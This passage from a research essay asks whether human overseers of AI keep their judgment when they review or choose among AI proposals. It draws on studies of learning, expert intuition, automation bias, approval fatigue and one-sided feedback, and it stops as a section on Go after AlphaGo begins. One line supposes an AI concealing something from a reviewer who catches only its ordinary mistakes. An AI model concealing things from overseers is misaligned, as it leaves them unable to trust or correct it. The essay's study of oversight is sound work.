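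Choosing did not hurt the students much on the original questions either. Without feedback, it helped them more than producing did. With feedback, producing helped slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is surprising given the generation effect, because the final test had no options and so should have favored the students who had produced answers.

Little and colleagues think that plausible options make people recall why each one is wrong. In earlier work, two of the researchers asked students which outer planet astronomers found by mathematical prediction. Students later remembered more about the wrong options if these were Uranus and Saturn, but not if they were Mercury and Mars, which anyone who knows the order of the planets can dismiss at once. Seeing a wrong option therefore wasn't enough to make students remember more about it. The experiments didn't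 record what students were thinking, so the idea that they recalled reasons is inferred from their later scores.

The students also had good conditions for thinking. They had over 20 seconds for each question, were encouraged to use all of it, and saw each question twice. An overseer who spends two seconds on a permission request is doing something quite different, and so is one whose AI offers five versions of the same plan, because she can see that they differ only in wording without knowing anything about the task. A good set of proposals would differ in ways she needs knowledge of the task to judge. For example, two contracts might cap liability in different places.

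If Little and colleagues are right, choosing exercises the skill when people have to work out why the other options would fail. An overseer who does this has to retrieve much of the knowledge she would need to produce a proposal herself.

### Learning from finished solutions

Research on worked examples shows that producing isn't always the better way to learn. In a 1985 study by John Sweller and Graham Cooper, some students learned algebra by solving problems, while others studied solved examples and solved a similar problem after each one. Studying the examples took much less time, and those students later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

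The usual explanation is that beginners who don't know a method have to search for one, which takes up the attention they need to notice how the problem works. A worked example removes the search. People generating "fast" from "rapid" already know the word, so they don't have this difficulty. The two findings are therefore compatible, because producing an answer helps people who can nearly do it already, while a beginner may first need to see how it is done.

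The advantage can reverse as people gain experience. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues reported in 2001 that trade apprentices learned more from worked examples when they were new to relay circuits, but later learned more from solving problems. An example that shows a beginner what to do next may only repeat what an experienced person already knows, and reading it takes time she could spend practising.

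If this carries over to oversight, an AI's proposals could help a junior lawyer more than a senior one. The junior could learn a great deal from reading good contracts, though people usually fear the opposite for apprentices. The senior lawyer would learn less from the same reading and might do better to draft. But students know that a worked example is correct, while a junior who doesn't know which AI drafts are sound could learn their flaws along with their methods. Sweller and Cooper's students also solved a problem after each example, which juniors who only review drafts would not do.

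### Judging new proposals

Most of these experiments tested memory for particular items. Students learned, for example, that Steamboat is the tallest geyser, and were later tested on that fact or a closely related one. An overseer has to notice that a clause is missing from a contract she has never seen. Remembering last month's contracts may help her, but only if she can tell what they have in common with this one.

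Better memory doesn't always change people's judgment. In *Multiple-choice quizzes improve memory for misinformation debunks*, people read fact-checks of false claims, and some then took a quiz. The quiz-takers later answered 61% of open questions about why the claims were false, compared with 34% for the others. But they were no less likely than the others to believe the claims. An overseer could similarly remember the reasons in her training manual and still approve the wrong plan.

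*A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, however, found that producing answers helped people learn multiplication, which is closer to a skill than remembering a list of words. The proposed explanation is that people who produce answers practise the mental procedure they will need later. This makes good sense for arithmetic, where the later task is also to produce an answer. An overseer's later task is to judge, so the same explanation could favour practice at judging. But when Kang and colleagues gave feedback, producing answers prepared people better than choosing them did, even when the later task was to choose.

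The experiments also mostly held the number of items constant, which real work doesn't, so a smaller benefit per item doesn't by itself show that choosers learn less in a year. Reviewing a contract is much faster than writing one. If drafting a contract taught a lawyer three times as much as reviewing one carefully, but took six times as long, she would learn twice as much in a day of reviewing. This advantage disappears if she reviews too fast to think about what she reads, and the later contracts of the day may teach her less than the earlier ones.

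A more serious gap is that these experiments studied people learning something new, while the fear about experienced overseers is that they will lose a skill they already have. In both experiments by Kang and colleagues, students who chose answers did better three days later than students who had filled in an unrelated questionnaire. That is evidence that choosing teaches something, but it may still be too little to maintain an expert's skill over several years. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who were already skilled.

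The evidence supports the claim that people usually learn more from producing an answer than from choosing one, if they can nearly produce it and then see the correct answer. It gives much less support to the claim that overseers who only choose will become worse at judging new proposals, which none of the experiments described here tested. Classroom and coding trials in which people lose access to AI come closer, because they measure what people can do alone.

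A direct test would have to compare choosers with producers who were already experienced. It would also need to vary feedback, because Kang and colleagues found that the advantage switched from choosing to producing when they added feedback. It should include a group who form their own answer before seeing the AI's options, since they would practice both. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would have to run the test twice, once with the same number of cases for every group and once with the same number of hours.

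## What expert judgment consists of and how it is maintained

Whether choosing among proposals exercises an experienced overseer's skill depends on what that skill is. Studies of chess players and firefighters suggest that experts mostly recognise familiar kinds of situation and seldom compare options.

### Recognising a situation

In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players choose a move. World-class players turned to the promising moves much sooner than weaker experts, though they did not consider many more moves overall. Mediocre players often did not consider the best move at all. De Groot thought that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

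In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon traced this speed to memory. They showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Strong players did much better than weak ones with positions from real games, but not with pieces placed at random, so a good general memory couldn't explain their success. Gobet and Simon (1996) describe other experiments in which strong players also remembered random positions better, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appeared. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which bring good moves to mind without a search through every possibility. Strong players still calculate at length when a position is complex and they have time.

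Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, described something similar in commanders of firefighting crews. He and his colleagues interviewed commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents, in which they made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. The commanders said they had not compared options at all, although the researchers had expected them to compare two each time because they had no time for more.

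Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander arrives at a fire and recognises what kind of fire it is. He then knows what to expect next, which signs to watch, what he can achieve and what the usual response is. He imagines carrying out that response in this particular building. If he thinks it would work, he gives the order. If he sees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he moves on to the next most typical action. If the fire does something he didn't expect, he reconsiders what kind of fire it is.

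The model rests largely on people's accounts of their own thinking, which Klein acknowledged may be distorted by poor memory. But one of its predictions is easy to test. If experts can manage without comparing options, the first option they think of should usually be good.

### What lies idle when the AI supplies the options

In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Klein, Wolf and colleagues tested this prediction with 16 skilled players. Each player thought aloud about four difficult positions, and the researchers noted the first move the player mentioned for each. Grandmasters had already analysed the games and awarded points to the moves they considered playable, which made up 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%). Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64%) were among these playable moves.

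*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) studied the same process in handball. In experiments of this kind, players see an attack in progress, imagine themselves with the ball and list what they could do next. The first option they think of tends to be better than the later ones, so a player can do well by taking it without looking further. *When to blink and when to think* found that, among 54 handball players, those who preferred to rely on intuition made faster and better choices, and that experts were the most intuitive. The better players may simply have had more reliable intuitions.

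Less skilled people can't rely on their first idea as much. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave 92 chess players 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to settle on the best. The first moves were not reliably better than the later ones, and players chose their first move only 37% of the time. In an earlier study of 34 players, some of them grandmasters, the quality of the moves fell from the first to the second to the third.

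Johnson and Raab pointed out that most decision experiments give people a list of options, so participants don't have to come up with their own. An overseer who chooses among an AI's proposals doesn't have to either. She can still imagine how each proposal would turn out, as Klein's commanders did with their plans. But she may not size up the situation herself, because the AI has already done so.

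Omissions are especially hard to catch when a lawyer reads the AI's draft without first considering what her client needs. She can see a badly worded clause on the page, but she will notice a missing one only if she expected it, and in Klein's model such expectations come from recognising what kind of case it is. She may check every clause in the draft correctly and still approve a contract that doesn't protect her client. If she considers the client's needs first, she uses much more of her skill, even if she never drafts a word. She also has her own standard for judging the AI's proposals if all of them are poor.

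Comparing options is also a somewhat unfamiliar task for many experts. Klein reported that experienced people in several fields made between 50% and 95% of their decisions by recognition and rarely compared options. He thought comparison suited novices and people who have plenty of time, must justify their choice, or need the best option rather than one that works. Some overseers fit that description, so asking them to compare proposals can be sensible, but their years of experience may have prepared them less well for it than we might expect from their seniority.

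### Whether overseers can learn from what they see

Wrong answers can come to mind as easily as right ones, and with as much conviction. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein much of his documenting its successes. They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, signs that reliably accompany what is true or what will happen next. The expert also needs the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

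Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular in this sense. There are usually signs that a building is about to collapse, and nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Long-range political forecasting is not regular, and experts do no better at it than attentive newspaper readers. Oversight includes both kinds of work. An overseer has reliable cues when checking whether a contract caps the client's liability, but may have very few when choosing which of five AI-suggested research directions deserves a year of work.

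AI can also make familiar cues less reliable. When a person writes a contract, clumsy wording often goes with careless thinking, so a reviewer can reasonably read more closely where the prose is poor. An AI may write equally smooth prose whether or not the substance is right. The reviewer's knowledge of the law is as useful as before, but the quality of the prose is a much weaker guide to where she should apply it.

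She could learn the AI's habits instead, such as a tendency to omit notice periods. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can know a system this way even if nobody can explain how it works, much as a skilled handler knows an animal. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether users manage it. They also note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An update may therefore change an AI's habits more suddenly than an animal's usually change.

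Feedback is a more serious problem, because an overseer can get it only on the proposals she approves. She may eventually hear how those went, but nobody uses the ones she rejects, so she doesn't find out whether they would have worked.

The reviewer from the earlier example judged 500 proposals, 100 of them flawed. She rejected 80 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. Assume that 20% of the flaws she approves are discovered within a month, 30% later, and 50% never. The table compares what she would see with what actually happened, both at her original skill level and at the lower level, where she catches only 50 of the flawed proposals.

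| | Original skill | Lower skill |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 400 | 430 |
| Flawed proposals approved | 20 | 50 |
| – flaw known within a month | 4 | 10 |
| – flaw known later | 6 | 15 |
| – flaw never known | 10 | 25 |
| Sound proposals rejected, never known | 20 | 20 |
| Approvals that look successful after a month | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Judgments that were correct | 92% | 86% |

At her original level, she made 40 mistakes and heard about 4 of them within the month. At the lower level, she made 70 and heard about 10. Her judgment has become much worse, but she sees only six more failures among hundreds of approvals, which she could easily attribute to bad luck.

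One-sided feedback also affects what she learns. If she wrongly believes that an unusual clause is dangerous, she will reject every draft that contains it and never see it work in a signed contract. Too much trust is easier to correct, because some of the bad drafts she approves will cause trouble. That might make her stricter over time, but seeing hundreds of approvals go well might make her more lenient. It is unclear from this example which effect would be stronger.

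Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lesson. They cite an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An overseer who rejects sound proposals faces a milder version of this problem, because her judgment also determines what evidence she will see.

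The problem is worse in some kinds of work than in others. A programmer who approves a faulty change may find out within the hour if it breaks a website, but perhaps not for years if it opens a security hole. Someone who picks one of three drafts learns at most how that draft turned out, so she could be pleased with her choice even if it was the worst of the three. Banks have long had a similar difficulty with loans, since they see which borrowers default but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

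An occasional report on her accuracy may not be enough. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. An overseer who learns that she misses a fifth of all flaws might likewise remain confident about the contract in front of her.

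People who produce work also wait a long time for some feedback, but they face many smaller tests along the way. A lawyer drafting a contract finds that two clauses contradict each other, or that a definition doesn't cover the case she had in mind, and has to fix the problem before going on. A programmer gets error messages within seconds. If the AI has already resolved these problems, the reviewer sees only the finished result and doesn't find out what she would have got wrong.

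### Whether judging depends on producing

Some of the most direct evidence that judging depends on producing comes from basketball. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed films of free shots to ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Each film stopped at one of ten points, some before the ball had left the shooter's hand. The participants then said whether the shot would go in, or that they didn't know.

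| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% |

The coaches and journalists had followed basketball for 17 years on average and watched it for about as many hours a week as the players trained, but they were not reliably better than the students. They gave a definite answer somewhat more often and were wrong somewhat more often, though both differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, years of watching had made them more confident but not more accurate.

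The players had their clearest advantage early in the shot, before the ball was in the air, when they had to judge from the shooter's body. At the moment of release, only the angle of the little finger distinguished the successful shots from the misses. Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the brain area that controls movement and measured how strongly the viewers' hand muscles responded. At the moment of release, the players' muscles responded more strongly to misses than to successful shots, while the other groups showed no such difference. The players seemed to be using their own experience of shooting to judge the shot.

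This is good evidence that elite players judge shots better, but weaker evidence that playing is the reason. People who are unusually good at reading movement may be more likely to become professionals. The coaches and journalists were also about nine years older than the players, and may have learned on the job to watch tactics rather than fingers. It would be very useful to know whether the coaches, who had stopped playing over nine years earlier on average, had kept some of the players' advantage, but the comparison pooled them with the journalists.

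Training studies avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide who practises. Aglioti and colleagues cite work in which people who learned a new movement became better at recognising it by sight, even if they couldn't see themselves while practising. Practice at producing the movement also improved their judgment of it.

Yet people can also judge actions they have never been able to perform. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) tested people born without arms. These participants were worse at recognising arm movements than leg movements when the actions were reduced to moving points of light, but not when the images were intact. Being able to perform an action seems to help when the evidence is poor and to be unnecessary when it is good. The evidence may also be poor in an overseer's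 hardest cases, though recognising an arm movement is very different from spotting a flaw in a contract.

Kahneman and Klein discuss a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise in livestock judges, grain inspectors, soil judges and people who interpret photographs. Grain inspectors, for example, can judge wheat without having to grow it. Shanteau found poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, admissions officers and clinical psychologists, even when they were experienced. The successful groups all had predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, and the things they judged didn't change while they were judging them. That last condition also holds for someone reviewing a contract, but not for someone overseeing an AI agent in the middle of a task.

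Some professions appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An overseer could likewise be excellent at finding an AI's ordinary mistakes but poor at noticing that it was concealing something, and she could easily take success at the first as evidence of skill at the second.

People can also recognise a good answer that they would not have found. Few people can name the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone agrees once they hear "sky". Strong grandmasters could see that an idea of Bobby Fischer's was right after someone led them through it, even if they would have missed it themselves. These examples support the view that judging an answer is a separate skill from finding one, and often an easier one. But a long contract or a large change to a program can't be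 checked in a second, as "sky" can.

It may even be possible to teach the cues directly. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they detected infections. Researchers asked them about specific cases and drew up a list of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of what doctors look for in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a training programme. An organisation could question its senior reviewers in the same way while they still have the skill.

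This evidence makes it unlikely that judging always depends on producing. Producing is a good way to learn what to look for, and it provides a lot of feedback. But people who learn only by judging can also become experts if they get feedback another way, as grain inspectors seem to. Much oversight of AI removes the producing without replacing it.

### How skills fade and what practice has to include

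Unused skills fade at different rates. In a 1998 review, which Gan and Gan summarise, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose skill faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Judging proposals is cognitive and demands accuracy, so it is among the skills that fade faster. Gan and Gan also cite research on safety-critical professions in which retention depended on the initial training, on practice or refresher courses, and on the complexity of the task. A lawyer who drafted contracts for twenty years before her firm adopted AI might therefore keep her skill longer than one who drafted them for two.

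These findings are about people who stopped practising, whereas an overseer still uses part of her skill every day. If she reads carefully, she keeps using her knowledge of what can go wrong with a clause. She gets less practice at deciding what a contract needs before she sees a draft, and at finding a solution when the obvious one fails, so those skills seem the most likely to fade. She could then get worse at catching omissions before she gets worse at catching errors in the text, though none of the studies described here tested this. Studies of pilots and endoscopists come closer to measuring such losses at work.

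Doing a job for years doesn't by itself keep a person good at it, as Shanteau's experienced stockbrokers illustrate. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for training designed to improve a particular skill. It requires a clear goal, a task just difficult enough to produce mistakes, full concentration, prompt feedback, and a chance to try again and correct the mistake. A violinist is practising in this sense when she repeats one hard passage while her teacher listens, but not when she plays a familiar piece at a wedding.

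Approving AI proposals all day is more like a musician playing at a wedding than practicing. Most proposals are sound, so few challenge the reviewer. Her concentration drops as the day goes on, she rarely hears about her mistakes, and she almost never judges the same case again. Reviewing more proposals would not change any of this.

People can get deliberate practice without going back to the old job, however. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. A law firm could give its reviewers contracts that led to disputes, have them say what each one lacked, and then show them what the dispute was about. The reviewers would get difficult cases and quick feedback, and they would have to think about what was missing without drafting anything. A collection of old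 disputes would still leave out flaws that never came to light. Gan and Gan also caution that whether designed exercises cover the range of cases in routine work has to be assessed task by task.

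## Errors reviewers make while the AI's proposal is in front of them

An overseer may approve a flawed proposal because she doesn't know enough to see the flaw, or because the AI's view talked her out of a correct judgment she would have made alone. Most experiments on reviewing last an hour or two, so they can show how often each of these happens during a review, but not whether skill declines over years.

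### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on her own. Someone who reads a suggested figure before making her own estimate tends to end up closer to it, whoever suggested it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion partly because a machine made it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

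Researchers first studied automation bias in fields such as aviation and medicine. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers after a computer aid misled them. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts are especially prone to relying too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer has an agent write code in a language she doesn't know.

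To measure how much a recommendation sways reviewers, researchers need to know what the reviewers would have decided without it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, working with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. They asked 72 experts and 156 non-experts to decide which of 48 real entries to a health competition should advance, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already assessed every entry. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without the AI, with its recommendation, or with its recommendation and reasons. The table gives the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's.

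| | No AI shown | Recommendation shown | Recommendation and reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries GPT-4 would reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Experts moved towards GPT-4's recommendation about as much as non-experts did. The session took 60 to 90 minutes, too short for anyone to lose a skill, so the shift must come from seeing the recommendation.

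Some of that shift was for the better. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve decisions further. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a revised version of the paper found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons, because people who read the reasons rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through.

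An AI's reasons give a reviewer something to check, but she may check them instead of the work. In a small study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking suggested that people who had an explanation looked at it more and at the shift plan less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that written explanations made people rely on AI predictions somewhat more without substantially changing their accuracy.

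### Errors that reviewers don't know enough to see

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a simpler checking task. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect, depending on the worker's group. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were incorrect.

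Workers judged about two thirds of the seven suggestions correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all of them.

Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate than the other workers (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more suspicious later, perhaps because they had to notice those errors for themselves.

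About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Part of their advantage may therefore come from being readier to reject figures, which helps when more than half of the suggestions are wrong. This could lower accuracy in a job where the AI is nearly always right.

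The kind of error mattered much more than the bonus or the typing. Workers caught 82% of errors that looked like slips in copying a number and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Deference alone is a poor explanation for this drop, since workers were told that an AI had produced every suggestion. Many workers probably didn't understand the rules well enough. But people may also defer more when they feel unsure, and Beck and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they had no group that read the tables without suggestions.

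More time doesn't necessarily make up for missing knowledge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first said how likely each option was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave their last judgment. One group also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

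GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants answered 74% correctly, or 73% with the suggestions, which was no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which does justify some extra confidence. Suppose that a participant who researches for 20 minutes finds the mistake in 30% of wrong answers and never comes to doubt a right one. If she starts at 75% confidence and finds no contradiction, she should move up to about 81%, even if the answer is wrong. But because she would catch some of the mistakes, her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests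 that they gave too much weight to finding nothing. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable model beat both the model and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all, and their correct answers followed shorter conversations than their wrong ones (an average of 4.5 messages from the participant, against 5.6). Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. The pattern didn't appear on the story questions, and it doesn't prove that cross-examining the model was useless, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. But if participants did answer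 this way, they were correcting the model only where they already knew better, which would happen less often with a stronger model.

### Approval fatigue

Overseers of AI agents get many small requests, such as permission to run a command or delete a file. If an agent made 200 requests a day and its user spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them would take her an hour and forty minutes. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so she might stop reading them.

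For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 13 of them with at least seven years of programming experience. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it run. But they found the agent's code hard to review, which is partly why some relied on its tests instead. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, so habits elsewhere may differ.

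*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers were evidently able and willing to check code, but they didn't apply the same care to all of the agent's requests.

Fatigue may not be the reason. Developers may have sensibly decided that some kinds of request aren't worth reading. The survey relied on self-reports, which can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could test for fatigue by planting the same risky request early in one session and late in another, then comparing how often people approve it.

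Reviewers also have less incentive to read an agent's proposals as agents improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on how much an organisation would have to pay people to keep checking properly. This amount rises sharply as AI errors become rare, because reviewers put in the same effort and nearly always find nothing.

In *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried that they were losing their understanding of their own codebase. The second worry is about knowledge of a particular program, which a good programmer can rebuild by reading the code, rather than about skill in judging code.

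### What a high agreement rate can mean

Organisations often know how many of the AI's proposals people accept, but not how many they should have accepted. Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that an abuser will attack the same victim again. An officer answers a set of questions, the program assigns a risk level, and the officer can raise it. Officers leave the program's rating unchanged in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation. They may be approving ratings without scrutiny, but the 95% figure isn't enough to establish this, because it doesn't show how many ratings they should have changed.

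The same 95% could arise in very different ways. The table gives three invented examples. Each has 1,000 cases and only two possible ratings, and officers change 50 of the ratings.

| | Program's errors | Errors officers correct | Correct ratings officers spoil | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good program, alert officers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair program, officers who change ratings at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
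| Poor program, officers who correct only the obvious errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Officers who are alert and have a good program would be ideal overseers, but if they changed ratings at random, they would do more harm than good. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires knowing which ratings were right. That is difficult with domestic violence because police give more protection to people rated as high risk. If no attack follows a high rating, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

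Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, staff audited 80 competition entries that an AI tool had passed or failed, and people had reached the same verdict as the tool on 70. But staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong for 53% of the entries that both the tool and people had rejected.

A defender of high agreement can reply that people should agree with a system that is usually right, and that they do so too rarely. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports this reply. It combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's own judgment, the person rejected its answer in 66% of the cases where it was right and 80% of the cases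 where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4 for telling good advice from bad.

These rates imply that, in every 100 cases, people lost about 14 correct answers by refusing good advice and about 3 by accepting bad advice. In another 10 cases, the person and the AI were both wrong to begin with. Deference therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the cases where people ended up sharing an AI error. In the rest, they had already made the same error themselves. People were right about 73% of the time with advice, compared with 69% without it, but the AI alone would have done better.

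This conflicts less than it seems to with the result for the competition screeners, who moved strongly towards GPT-4. Both they and the people in the datasets of Berger and colleagues mostly held to their own view. Without AI, the screeners disagreed with GPT-4 on 46% of entries, and seeing its recommendation cut this to 27%, removing about two fifths of the disagreement. The people in the Berger datasets gave way in a little under a third of disagreements.

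The reply is weaker for oversight because it depends on the AI being right much more often than the person and on all errors doing about the same harm. An overseer is supposed to stop the rare proposal that would do serious harm. If she learns to agree more often, her average accuracy may rise while she approves more of these harmful proposals.

### Options that never appear

An overseer with perfect judgment can still choose only from the drafts the AI shows her, and all of them may be poor. Asking for more drafts helps less than one might expect, because drafts from the same model tend to share flaws.

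The earlier figure of 83% for a set of five drafts depends on the drafts succeeding or failing independently. If the model instead misunderstands 40% of tasks, failing on every draft, and gets half of its drafts right on the rest, each draft still has a 30% chance of being acceptable, but a set of five contains an acceptable one only 58% of the time. No number of drafts can raise that above 60%. An overseer who can only choose among the drafts can't get past this limit, but one who sees that the model has misunderstood the task can say so and ask again.

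Seeing a proposal may also make it harder to think of anything else. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineers to design things such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them an example first. Those who saw it copied more of its features, including ones the instructions ruled out. If an AI's proposals have the same effect, an overseer who finds them all unsatisfactory may still write something much like them.

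Evidence on whether AI narrows the range of ideas is mixed. Business Data Solutions' *The Crowdless Future?* (2026) summarises a comparison of business ideas from 125 people with ideas that researchers obtained from GPT-4. Raters gave the human ideas an average novelty score of 3.51, against 3.23 for GPT-4 ideas from separate sessions and 3.47 for those from a single session, so how the researchers prompted GPT-4 made more difference than whether a human or an AI had the idea. AI helped people reach beyond their own specialty in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, where research staff working without AI leaned towards technical solutions.

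The overseer can narrow the range further by rejecting unconventional options. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), people tend to associate novelty with impracticality, even when they say they want creative ideas. The screening experiment also gave some evidence that the AI's reasons led people to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

### Separating deference from deskilling

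The repeated test of unaided judgment described earlier can separate deference from deskilling if researchers also test the same people with the AI's verdict showing. Suppose reviewers at first catch 80% of flawed proposals when they can't see the AI's verdict and 60% when they can see that the AI has endorsed the proposal. A year later, they catch 50% with the endorsement showing. The table shows two ways this could happen, assuming they reject the same share of sound proposals as before.

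| Flawed proposals caught | Start, verdict hidden | Start, verdict shown | One year later, verdict hidden | One year later, verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More deference | 80% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Deskilling | 80% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A company that tested its reviewers only with the verdict showing would see the same decline in both cases. It could distinguish the two by also testing reviewers with the verdict hidden.

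Hiding the verdict doesn't remove all of the AI's influence, because the proposal itself can anchor reviewers. So in some trials, reviewers should write down what a good answer would have to contain before they see the AI's proposal. If after a year they can still list the right things but no longer notice when the AI's draft omits them, the draft is distracting them. If their lists no longer include those things, they have probably lost some of the skill.

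Recchia and colleagues came closest to this design, since they worked with people over several weeks and recorded a judgment before each AI answer. But their participants were new to law, surgery and Lojban, so they had little skill to lose. Lane and colleagues studied experts and included a condition without AI, but each person took part in only one session.

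## Professional Go since AlphaGo

Unlike the experiments on reviewers, professional Go has a record of what experts decided without help, both for decades before they had strong AI to learn from and for several years afterwards. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Choi and colleagues recount that Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. Lee said that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

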